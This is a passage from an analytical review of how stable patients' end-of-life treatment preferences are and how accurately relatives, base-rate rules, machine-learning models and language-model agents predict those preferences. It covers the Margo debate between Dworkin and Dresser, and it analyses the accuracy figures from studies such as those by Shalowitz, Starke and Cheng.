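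Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, interviewed 104 Americans whose doctors expected them to live six months or less. The patients chose between extending life, even if it meant more pain, and relieving pain, even if it meant a shorter life. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* covers 85 people in Granada, Spain. *National End-of-Life Treatment Preferences Are Stable Over Time* compares answers from roughly 600 older Americans in 2012 and 2018 about life-prolonging treatment at the end of life. Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2026), in *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect on Code Status*, checked the records of 1,340 surviving patients from the Swiss trial of code status discussions.

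| People | Time between answers | Same preference |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with advanced cancer | 1 month | 81% |
| Older people in Granada | 18 months | 86% |
| Swiss hospital patients, code status on record | 3.2 years on average | 88% |
| Older Americans, if severely disabled | 6 years | 86% |
| Older Americans, if in severe pain | 6 years | 76% |

The Swiss figure is probably too high. Bissmann and colleagues used the code status from each patient's latest hospital stay, but 500 of the 1,340 patients had not been readmitted since the trial. If all 163 changes occurred among the 840 who had been readmitted, 19% of that group changed their code status.

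### Whose preferences are steadier

Auriemma and colleagues found steadier preferences among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illness. But seriously ill people can still change their preferences, as some of the cancer patients did. How well patients understand their illness may matter more. Within a month, 29% of the cancer patients who didn't describe themselves as terminally ill changed their preference, compared with 12.5% of those who did. Age and sex don't help much in predicting who will change. None of the nine studies in Murali's review that looked at demographic factors linked either to instability.

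In the 2014 review, people who had engaged in advance care planning also had more stable preferences. Planning may make preferences more stable, or people with stable preferences may be more likely to plan. Later evidence favors the second explanation, because planning had no significant effect on whether preferences changed in three randomized trials that Murali and colleagues reviewed. People who sign directives may therefore have had more stable preferences to begin with. A predictor would mostly serve patients without directives, so stability figures from people with directives probably overstate how stable its patients' preferences are.

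People who reject life-prolonging treatment are less likely to change their minds than people who want it. Physician's Weekly reports that of the older Americans who said in 2012 that they would reject such treatment if severely disabled, 92% said the same in 2018. For severe pain, the figure was 86%. The overall agreement in the table implies that those who had wanted treatment changed their minds much more often. Assuming that 70 to 75% of people rejected treatment in 2012, close to the 69% that Skolarus and colleagues found in the same national survey, about 70% of those who had wanted it despite severe disability still wanted it six years later, as did only about half of those who had wanted it despite severe pain.

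Some of this asymmetry arises because the groups differ in size. Suppose that 70 people refuse treatment, 30 want it, and seven in each group switch. The groups stay the same size, but 10% of the refusers have changed their minds, compared with 23% of those who wanted treatment. A large majority also makes people's answers look more consistent over time than they are. If 70% of people refuse on each occasion, two unrelated sets of answers would still match 58% of the time.

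### Why a second answer differs from the first

A person's values sometimes change. In *Longitudinal Health-Related Values Discussions for Patients Undergoing Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant*, Goldberg, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked 31 cancer patients at a New York hospital about their values up to six times, from before a transplant until a year after it. One patient said beforehand that mobility was the ability they couldn't imagine living without. A month after the transplant, the same patient said thinking clearly mattered most.

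In other cases, patients' preferences change because their circumstances do, even though their values stay the same. *Charting the future*, a 2026 study of people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions, found a preference against hospital admission in 53% of nursing home charts a year before death and in 87% during the last six weeks. Some of the increase came from staff filling in charts that had listed no preference. But a patient who cares most about comfort could also sensibly accept a hospital stay while it might relieve her symptoms and decline it once she is dying.

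The way a doctor asks can also change the answer, as the Swiss trial showed, but the effect may fade. Half the patients whose doctors used the trial's checklist initially preferred a do-not-resuscitate order. At follow-up, 36% had one on record, although that figure leaves out patients who had died. In the checklist group, more people had switched to wanting resuscitation (9.2%) than to refusing it (2.7%). In the usual-care group, more had switched to refusing it (7.3%) than to wanting it (5.1%). Bissmann and colleagues suspect that doctors at later admissions, who had no training with the checklist, went back to the usual way of asking.

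Finally, measurement is noisy because people misunderstand questions, answer carelessly or are close to undecided. Suppose everyone has a fixed preference but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two interviews would then disagree for 18% of people, almost the same as the 19% of cancer patients whose answers changed within a month. With four interviews, 34% would appear to change their preference at least once, and with seven, 52% would.

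This may account for much of the instability that Murali and colleagues found. In the better studies, each additional interview raised the share of patients who changed their preferences by about seven percentage points, which is also the average increase in the invented example. The length of follow-up made no difference. They take this pattern as evidence that preferences are highly dynamic, but random error would produce it too. Error can't explain all of the instability, because some of the changes were linked to hopelessness, depression, a recent hospital stay or a mistaken idea of the prognosis.

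Each of these causes calls for a different response from anyone who uses old data. If a patient's values have changed, the old evidence about them is misleading. If only her circumstances have changed, her old values still apply, and the family has to work out what they imply now. If her answers varied because of noise, it helps to combine several of them. If framing influenced her answer, it helps to find out what the doctor asked.

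Proposals to infer values from a lifetime of data assume that values are more stable than treatment preferences, and some evidence supports this. The transplant patients described themselves as people in much the same way throughout the year, although their sources of strength and ideas of living well shifted. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that 86% were consistent about whether staying independent was important to them, and 61% about whether extending life was. Nearly everyone rated independence as important, though, which left little room for change. But Murali and colleagues found that broad goals changed as often as specific preferences. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and concluded that researchers had concentrated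 on particular treatments and neglected what matters most to older people. Few participants in those studies were over 80.

### Predicting life with an illness

Many statements about future treatment are forecasts. A healthy woman who writes that she would rather die than use a wheelchair is predicting how that life would feel. Such predictions tend to be too gloomy, because people picture what they would lose and overlook what would remain and how much they would adapt. Murali and colleagues also point to projection bias, people's tendency to assume that their current preferences will persist when their health and emotions change.

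Some patients in Goldberg's interviews adapted to their limitations. Before the transplant, one patient defined living well as staying in shape, doing what they used to do, and seeing family. Six months later, the same patient defined it as getting used to a "new normal" with physical limitations, eating ice cream, and sleeping better. The patient who had named mobility as essential said, "I've come to terms with the whole physical abilities." These individual remarks from a small study don't show how often people adapt. Others may never adapt to constant pain or to a disease that keeps causing new losses.

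Healthy people also revise their forecasts without living through the illness. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary of research by Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and others, describes interviews in which older adults judged whether conditions would be worse than death. For four of the five most severe conditions, including coma and constant uncontrolled pain, a quarter to a third of those who had said "worse than death" later said "better". Few of them can have changed their answers because they had lived through the condition. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, partly because of random variation in their answers.

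Even in Marchegiani's example, Alice may have mispredicted what she would want, because she was healthy when she wrote to her friend about paralysis and life on a machine. A predictor trained on that message would reproduce her forecast, including any mistake in it, as would her sister or a directive that Alice had signed.

Substituted judgment doesn't settle which of a patient's changing preferences to follow. *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the standard as what the patient would have wanted "in the circumstances at hand". That could mean Alice's choice in the first week after the crash, or her choice after two years of living with paralysis. A developer predicting her choice has to pick one, and almost nothing in her own messages could reveal the second.

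### What people remember of their earlier wishes

People may forget what they used to want, so asking them whether their preferences have changed may not give a reliable answer. When Bissmann and colleagues telephoned 669 of the Swiss patients, only 35% remembered the discussion about resuscitation from about three years earlier.

This weakens one of the most reassuring results, from *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018). The study followed 5,726 Dutch people with advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, researchers asked those who had been through a major event, such as an illness or a death in the family, whether it had changed their views about the end of life. About 97% said their views were the same or stronger, and under 2% said they had changed. In Granada, where researchers directly compared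 people's earlier and later answers, 14% changed over the same length of time.

The Dutch participants had signed directives and belonged to associations with strong views on dying, so their views may really have been steadier. But people whose views change slowly may also believe they have always held their current views. In the same 18-month periods, 6 to 10% of members of the Dutch right-to-die association who had been through such an event altered a directive or wrote a new one. Some of these changes were probably practical, such as naming a different representative.

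Dated text has an advantage over the memories of patients and relatives for tracking how preferences change. An email from 2019 still shows what a patient wrote that year, even if she or her daughter now remembers her views differently.

### How a recorded preference ages

A simple model shows how quickly a recorded preference could become outdated. Suppose there are two options, and each year a person has a 5% chance of switching from the one they prefer to the other. If the probability that a record is still right is *p*, a year later it is 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), because some people leave the recorded preference and others return to it. The amount by which *p* exceeds one half therefore shrinks by a tenth every year. A record that was right at first is still right after *t* years with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ, which is about 80% after five years and 67% after ten. About 60% of people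 will have kept the same preference throughout the ten years, and the rest of the 67% will have switched and come back.

The model assumes that the original record was correct, that everyone is equally likely to switch, that the risk is the same every year, and that switching is equally likely in both directions. It predicts 77% agreement after six years, close to the older Americans' figure for severe pain and well below their 86% for severe disability. It fits the cancer patients badly. If their 19% disagreement after one month reflected steady switching, their original answers would predict their current ones little better than a coin toss within six months, but the other groups kept far more of their preferences over much longer periods. Real data seem to show a good deal of disagreement immediately, then a slow decline in agreement. Either noise or a mixture of steady people and waverers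 would produce this pattern.

The assumption that people switch in both directions at the same rate matters most in practice. Suppose instead that each year 3% of people who refuse treatment switch to wanting it, and 7% of those who want it switch to refusing it. In the long run, 70% of people would refuse treatment.

| Age of the record | Equal switching | Record of a refusal | Record of wanting treatment |
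|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| 5 years | 80% | 88% | 71% |
| 10 years | 67% | 80% | 54% |
| 20 years | 56% | 74% | 39% |

After about 12 years, a record of wanting treatment is more likely to be wrong than right. A computer that therefore predicted refusal would override the patient's own words with a population average, because most people refuse. That may be the best statistical guess, but the P4's designers wanted to avoid this kind of reasoning from other people's preferences, and a family should know when an answer is based on it.

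### Margo and the authority of the earlier self

So far the aim has been to find out what the patient wants now, but people disagree about whether a patient's present wishes should count at all once she has dementia. The standard example is Margo, whom the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in *Life's Dominion*. She has serious, permanent dementia and seems happy. Suppose that years ago, while she had capacity, she refused treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia, and that she now has an illness that will kill her without treatment and wants to be treated.

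In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) distinguished two ways of seeing a person with dementia, either as she is now or in light of her whole life, of which dementia is the last stage. He gave priority to the whole life. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, explains that this view rests on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things, such as a round of golf, and someone who doesn't care for golf isn't making a mistake. Critical interests concern what makes a life go well or badly, and a person is worse off if they go unmet. Margo's pleasures are experiential, but her directive expressed a critical interest in how her life should end, and Dworkin thought ignoring it would violate her autonomy and dignity. His argument also requires Margo to be the same person who signed the directive. Some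 philosophers deny this when the links of memory and personality are gone, but Dworkin held that identity survives dementia.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, others should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten their death. Her *Advance Care Planning* gives three reasons for limiting such directives, which are the barriers to an informed choice, people's poor ability to predict the quality of life with dementia, and the possible harm to those living with it. Margo can be harmed now, and the person who signed the directive had never experienced the life with dementia that she was rejecting.

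The research on misprediction supports Dresser when people refuse treatment in a directive because they expect to be miserable. If Margo refused because she expected to be frightened and wretched, but she is cheerful, her reason no longer applies. Dworkin's argument is strongest for a woman who expected to be content and refused anyway, because she didn't want her life to end in a state she considered undignified, or wanted her savings to go to her grandchildren. Her happiness doesn't show that she made a mistake. The harder question is whether she had the right to decide this for someone who can no longer understand the reason and wants to live.

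Other philosophers question whether the choice is between a past self with values and a present self with only pleasures. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer have critical interests. If she is right, a patient who insists on continuing to live may be expressing a value and not just a desire. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the more radical position that respect for autonomy requires honoring only the desires a person still has.

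Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, put similar cases to 1,445 Americans. When a stranger with dementia had earlier refused treatment but now wanted it, 78% of participants would treat, compared with 59% when they imagined themselves as the patient. Most people sided with the present wish, but they gave more weight to their own earlier decisions than to other people's. The patients who now wanted treatment were also described as happy, and those who now refused it as depressed, so participants may have been responding partly to the patient's mood. No participant was older than 51.

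A predictor's developers choose between Dworkin and Dresser when they decide how much weight to give Margo's latest remarks, even though this looks like a technical decision. If they train the predictor on decades of her emails from before the illness, it will predict her earlier view. If they give extra weight to her latest remarks, its prediction will shift towards her current wish to live.

### Dates, recent statements and a ceiling on accuracy

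A model that uses old evidence needs the date of each statement and, ideally, the patient's health, mood and capacity when she made it. Clinicians copy old text into new notes, so the date a sentence first appeared matters more than the date on the latest note. Recent statements usually deserve more weight. In the model with equal switching, the odds that a preference still holds are 19 to 1 after one year and about 2 to 1 after ten. If two accurate records conflict, the newer one makes the older one irrelevant. When records are noisy, older ones still matter, because five years of consistent refusals suggest that one contrary answer last month might be a mistake.

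A patient's new preference might be a considered response to new facts or a product of despair in a hospital bed. Always favoring the latest statement, or the most frequent one, doesn't distinguish between the two. If the patient can still speak, her doctors can ask her. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, insist that AI must not replace a patient's current account when she can take part.

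People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any predictor, whether a program or a relative, can appear. Consider a test that scores a model against one interview, with people who give the same answer 81% of the time when asked again, as the cancer patients did after a month. If everyone has a fixed preference but gives the wrong answer about 11% of the time, a model that predicted every true preference correctly would score about 89%. If instead 62% of people never waver and the other 38% answer at random, no model could be expected to score above 81%, because random answers can't be predicted. If preferences don't really change between the interviews, the highest score a model could be expected to reach is between 81% and 89%.

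Researchers who test a predictor should therefore interview the same people twice, a few weeks apart, and report how often their two answers match alongside the model's score. The ceiling also limits how much a model can improve on guessing the most common choice for everyone. If 70% of people would refuse treatment and the ceiling is 85%, even the best possible model would beat that guess by only 15 percentage points.

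## Tests of how accurately people and algorithms predict patients' choices

Before a hospital uses an algorithm to predict what a patient would want, it needs to know whether the algorithm predicts more accurately than the patient's relatives, who make these decisions now. It also needs to know whether the algorithm is more accurate than base-rate prediction, which assigns every patient the choice most people make. Base-rate prediction uses no data about the individual, so if the algorithm does no better, the patient's records or posts have added little.

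### How well relatives predict

The usual figure for how accurately relatives predict patients' choices comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006). It combined 16 studies that presented imagined situations separately to 2,595 patients and their surrogates. In one situation, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery unlikely. The patient says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and the surrogate predicts the answer. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

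Accuracy varies widely around this average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of research on situations in which the patient's mind is impaired, reports a median accuracy of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research on African American dialysis patients in which only 35% of patients and surrogates agreed about the goals of care, and agreement was largely unrelated to the surrogates' confidence.

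Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law. Earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy either. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, suggests that such conversations only make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". However, two small studies in the dementia review found otherwise. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not. Knowing a patient's stated values can therefore help a person predict the patient's choices, although surrogates in the second study still averaged only 63% accuracy.

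Relatives may predict less accurately when making real decisions than in these tests. They have to absorb medical facts while frightened and grieving, and many don't try to predict the patient's choice. The life-story study cites research in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, October 2026) reports evidence that surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia influence what they recommend.

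### Guessing what most people want

Relatives' predictions look less impressive when compared with those of a rule that uses no personal information about the patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, built such a rule from opinion polls. Most Americans think life without the ability to reason, remember and communicate is no better than death, but many want treatment if there is even a small chance of keeping those abilities. The rule therefore predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of keeping those abilities, and that they don't want it if the chance is lower.

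When the researchers tried the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies, it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. Both scores are well above 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier and more familiar, such as resuscitation in a coma. Many scenarios gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to decide whether phrases such as "unlikely" counted as good or bad prospects, which may have raised the rule's score slightly. Even so, relatives who had lived with the patient for years were not measurably more accurate than a one-sentence rule about what Americans tend to want.

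Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, also found that statistical models of what older patients choose predicted patients' preferences more accurately than surrogates did. The scenarios ranged from the patients' current health to Alzheimer's disease, terminal cancer and coma, and the treatments included tube feeding and resuscitation.

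*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* provides data for checking base-rate prediction for each decision. Two hundred patients and their surrogates considered a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot, and two kinds of clinical trial. The right-hand column below shows how often a person would have been right by predicting the majority's choice for every patient, calculated from the study's counts and overall accuracy.

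| Choice | Surrogates right | Majority choice right |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard trial or drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Trial that adapts as results come in, or drug | 49% | 58% |
| Average | 76.5% | 81% |

Predicting the majority choice for every patient would have been more accurate than the surrogates every time, even when surrogates were right for 96% of patients. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which is high when most people give the same answer. It divides the improvement over chance by the greatest possible improvement, so 1 means perfect agreement. In the first row, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so two unrelated sets of answers would match 95.1% of the time. Kappa is therefore (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. For the adaptive trial, kappa was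 slightly below zero, meaning that surrogates matched patients slightly less often than expected by chance.

Relatives can sometimes identify a patient whose wish is unusual, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Of the five patients who would have refused the drug, surrogates correctly identified one. Base-rate prediction would have identified none, because it predicts the most common choice for every patient. Surrogates scored lower only because they also predicted refusal for four patients who wanted the drug.

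The kind of error matters too. If 70% of patients would refuse life support, predicting refusal for everyone is 70% accurate, but every error withholds treatment from someone who wants it. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, in part because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. To the extent that these orders reflect what patients want, predicting refusal for everyone would be wrong more often for Black and Hispanic patients. Studies should therefore report accuracy separately for people who want treatment and people who refuse it, and for different groups of patients.

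### Three models trained on a Swiss survey

Starke and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how well machine learning predicts real people's wishes, reported in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a long-running study of older adults. The models predicted whether each participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

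Starke and colleagues trained a simple model on demographic facts, a clinical model on information likely to be in an electronic health record, and a personalized model on richer information about the individual. They tested each model with fivefold cross-validation, training it on four-fifths of the participants, predicting the answers of the remaining fifth, and repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

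Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, gives approximate figures for how accurately people and algorithms predict patients' choices.

| Predictor | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Partners, in about 800 couples | Their knowledge of the person | About 58% |
| Simple model | Facts such as age, sex, education and children | Above 60% |
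| Clinical model | The same, plus facts such as illnesses, smoking, vaccinations and cancer screening | Better than partners |
| Personalized model | All of this, plus answers about values, prayer, loneliness and personality | Above 70% |

The clinical and personal information together therefore added about ten percentage points at most. Participants answered direct questions about their values, such as how important it was to them not to be a burden, not to die alone, or to have physical contact. Yet demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of both medical history and stated values. This casts some doubt on the hope that records and posts could reveal a person's wishes through their values, since the values here were stated directly and did not have to be inferred.

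One explanation is that the survey covered the wrong values. Someone who cares deeply about not dying alone could either accept or refuse resuscitation. Another is that demographics partly reflect values, since an 85-year-old and a 55-year-old tend to see the end of life differently. In that case, survey answers would add less to a model that already includes age.

How good the best model's 70.6% accuracy is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 60% did, predicting "yes" for everyone would be 60% accurate, and the model improved on that by 10.6 points. If 68% did, it improved by only 2.6 points. People's inconsistency also limits the possible improvement. If it capped accuracy at 85%, the model achieved 10.6 of the 25 possible points in the first case and 2.6 of 17 in the second.

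The comparison may also be unfair to partners, because many of them answered "I don't know", which a model never does. That answer can be better for a patient than a confident mistake, but it can lower the partners' score. In a hypothetical example, 20% of partners say "I don't know" and the rest are right 72.5% of the time. If every "I don't know" counts as an error, partners score 58%. If the partners who didn't know had tossed a coin instead, the score would be 68%, even though they knew nothing more.

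Earp and colleagues call this work a preliminary prototype resembling their P4. It seems closer to the PPP, because the models learned patterns from a population survey and applied them to each participant. Even the clinical model used survey answers, not health records. The answers covered facts a record might contain, but all participants answered the same questions in the same format. Real records are full of gaps and pasted text, and they come from whichever doctors the patient happened to see. The same kinds of facts taken from hospital records would therefore probably predict choices no more accurately than the survey answers did.

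### Language models that learn from earlier choices

A language model could instead learn from a few of the patient's own decisions. Researchers often collect these through a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two imaginary options that differ in several ways. One treatment might offer longer survival but cost more and leave the patient less able to do everyday tasks. Someone who repeatedly accepts shorter survival to avoid such limitations shows how they weigh the two.

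Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 simulated patients, generated from the choices of people who had had cancer. Each simulated patient answered 48 questions about treatments that varied in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy.

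In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers, barely better than a coin toss, to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 also did better when the two treatments differed more obviously, which is when families need the least help.

Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's accuracy with that of surrogates in other studies, which asked different questions. No participants' relatives took part in their own study. The researchers later described the work as predicting average choices from homogeneous data, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 can distinguish one patient's priorities from another's.

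They addressed this in a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, about accepting a kidney for transplant. The 605 synthetic patients chose between kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait. This time each patient had different priorities, which the researchers drew from a mixed logit, a statistical model of real patients' choices.

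In such a model, every patient has a personal weight for each feature. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding the results gives each kidney a score, *V*. The patient usually picks the kidney with the higher score, but not always. The probability of choosing kidney A over kidney B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

The simulated patients were somewhat inconsistent, as real people are. A patient chose option A over option B 73% of the time if A scored one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scored two points higher. Even a predictor that knew every weight exactly would therefore be wrong 27% of the time when the lead was one point.

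Each patient made six choices, and GPT-4 predicted one of them from some of the others. It was right for 75.5% of patients when given one other choice, 78.2% when given three and 80.0% when given five. Using five choices instead of one produced about 27 more correct predictions among 605 patients.

GPT-4 may have predicted choices mostly from what people in general want in a kidney. It was 75.5% accurate with only one choice from the patient, whereas predictions in the cancer study were 53% accurate with five answers, and it is hard to learn much about anyone from one choice. Many of the kidney pairs probably had an option that most patients preferred. A fair test would also measure how often GPT-4 was right without any of the patient's choices, and how often the majority's choice was right.

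GPT-4's stated confidence averaged 75.6 out of 100 with one known choice and about 79 with three or five, close to its actual accuracy. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether predictions made with high confidence are right more often than the rest, which a family needs to know. A model that gave every prediction a confidence of 79 would look just as good on average.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models with simple statistical models, which the GPT-4 studies did not do. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, a moral question about other people rather than a choice about their own care. The language models used 20 of a participant's decisions to predict others. When participants had to pick one patient, these examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 58% to 64% but left Gemini 1.5 Pro's at 64%. Simple statistical models fitted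 to the same 20 decisions reached about 82%.

The participants' answers therefore contained plenty of information about their individual priorities, but the language models failed to use it. Google has since replaced these models, and its current ones may do better. Still, a developer who has a patient's answers to structured questions should try an ordinary statistical model first. A language model's main advantage is that it can read emails and notes, which these experiments didn't include.

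### Agents trained by the people they represent

Two small studies tested language-model predictors with people who had helped train them. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) recruited 15 adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, for workshops with a program called ACPAgent. The participants imagined five stages of a worsening illness, from a treatable infection, through incurable cancer and severe side effects of treatment, to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing. At each stage they decided whether they would want resuscitation.

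Before each decision, participants entered their preferences, such as how much cost they would tolerate. They made their choice before seeing ACPAgent's suggestion, so it couldn't sway them. The program, which ran on GPT-4o, then added their ratings and any disagreement to its instructions for the next stage. The researchers did not fine-tune a model, because that would have been too slow for a live workshop.

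ACPAgent and the participants agreed 86.7% of the time, or in 65 of 75 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 93%, but the range is wider because each participant made five of them. Prospects were also much better in the first two scenarios than in the last three, and a rule like Shalowitz's might tell them apart without any information about the participant. Sim and colleagues built the prototype mainly to learn how people would want to use such an agent. Some wanted decision support and others wanted a proxy, but the researchers thought the most promising role was an advocate that learns a person's preferences over time and speaks for them in care planning.

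In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported a test of a P4 trained on people's responses to dilemmas, with 12 pairs of participants and surrogates. The P4 predicted 81.7% of the participants' choices correctly, surrogates alone 55.0%, and surrogates with the P4's help 61.7%. These percentages are consistent with as few as 60 choices, or five per pair.

| Predictor | Right, if there were 60 decisions | Accuracy | Plausible range (95% interval) |
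|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | 49 | 81.7% | 70–89% |
| Surrogates | 33 | 55.0% | 42–67% |
| Surrogates helped by the P4 | 37 | 61.7% | 49–73% |

These ranges are too narrow because they treat the decisions as independent. A person with a firm view gives similar answers to several dilemmas, and a surrogate who misunderstands that person is wrong about several of them. If the results within a pair correlate at 0.3, the 60 decisions contain about as much information as 27 independent ones (60 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)). The P4's range then widens to 64%–92%.

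The P4's lead of 16 decisions over surrogates is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But these surrogates' accuracy was well below the usual 68%, so either the dilemmas were hard or the surrogates were unusually poor predictors. With 12 people, one or two poorly matched pairs could make a large difference. Researchers would also need to compare the P4's accuracy with that of always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma before attributing its lead to information about the individual.

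Surrogates who had the P4's help got only four more decisions right, a difference that could easily be chance. If they had adopted all its answers, they would have matched its score of 81.7%, so they must have departed from its advice at least 12 times. Starke and Jox had predicted that relatives would feel unable to overrule an accurate P4, but surrogates in this small test seem to have overruled it readily and lost most of the possible benefit. Relatives facing a real decision, with a doctor waiting for an answer, might defer more.

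### Digital twins and people's own consistency

Hopes for the P4 also rest on digital twins, language models set up to answer as a particular person would. Earp and colleagues cite research in which a model personalized with interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with "about 85%" accuracy, close to how consistently people gave the same answers themselves two weeks later.

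Joon Sung Park and colleagues found that the twins reproduced people's answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The participants repeated about 81% of their own answers, so the twins were right about 69% of the time (0.85 × 81%). Dividing by people's consistency is reasonable, but a family that hears "85%" could easily expect 15 mistakes in 100 predictions, when the twins made about 31.

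The survey asked about matters such as politics and social attitudes, which people discuss far more often than treatments such as ventilators. Earp and colleagues think it is not unreasonable to assume that the ability to predict answers would transfer to medicine after further research. It might, but the interviews lasted about two hours and asked people directly about their lives and opinions. A twin built from old emails would lack whatever the emails left out, because no interviewer would have asked about it.

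Twins can also distort people in a consistent direction. The models that Di Cursi and colleagues tested made people with extreme traits seem more average. *Who Gets the Kidney?* adds that asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the variety of opinion in a population, because the random variation in its answers doesn't reflect real differences between people.

### Answers given on purpose

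All the personalized predictors tested so far learned from people's answers to researchers' questions. None learned a patient's wishes from clinic notes, messages or social media.

| Test | What the predictor knew about the person | People tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | Nothing | Participants in earlier studies | 78.5% |
| Starke and colleagues | Survey answers | 1,811 Swiss adults | Up to 70.6% |
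| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 28 treatment choices | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | One to five choices | 605 synthetic patients | 75.5–80.0% |
| Sim and colleagues | Stated preferences and feedback | 15 adults | 86.7% |
| Thiha and colleagues | Responses to dilemmas | 12 pairs | 81.7% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the questions differed in difficulty. The simplest rule in the table, which ignores the individual, scored higher than the best Swiss model, but it was tested on easier scenarios. To compare the methods, researchers would have to test them all on the same questions about the same people.

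When a program predicts choices well from answers people gave deliberately, that is evidence for asking people about their values. A person who has just told a program how she feels about cost and dependence has already done much of her advance care planning, and the program applies her answers to a new situation. This could be very useful, but only for people who took part while they were well, whereas mining records and posts was meant to help everyone else.

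The closest thing to a test of indirect evidence involves people's life stories. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* examined whether such a narrative could guide predictions about end-of-life decisions, and found that it could not do so adequately. Like a digital footprint, a life story can reveal a lot about a person without mentioning treatment. Software might find patterns in life stories that human readers miss, but this needs to be shown.

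The P4's developers have turned towards using answers that people give deliberately. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, now describes a "patient co-pilot" that uses structured scenarios to learn how a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort and independence, shift with the circumstances. It is meant to show which values lie behind each suggestion and to point out inconsistencies. This version is more like a decision aid than the original idea of a model trained on somebody's emails. The team plans to extend it for people who are ageing alone, among others.

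A University of Washington project aims to build an AI surrogate from information that hospitals already collect, so it addresses more directly what existing records can reveal. The work was at an early research stage, and no patients had used the system, when Ars Technica reported on it in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* in 2025. The article points out that some patients, such as young people injured in accidents, may never have expressed any preference. Their hospital records would consist mostly of clinical facts.

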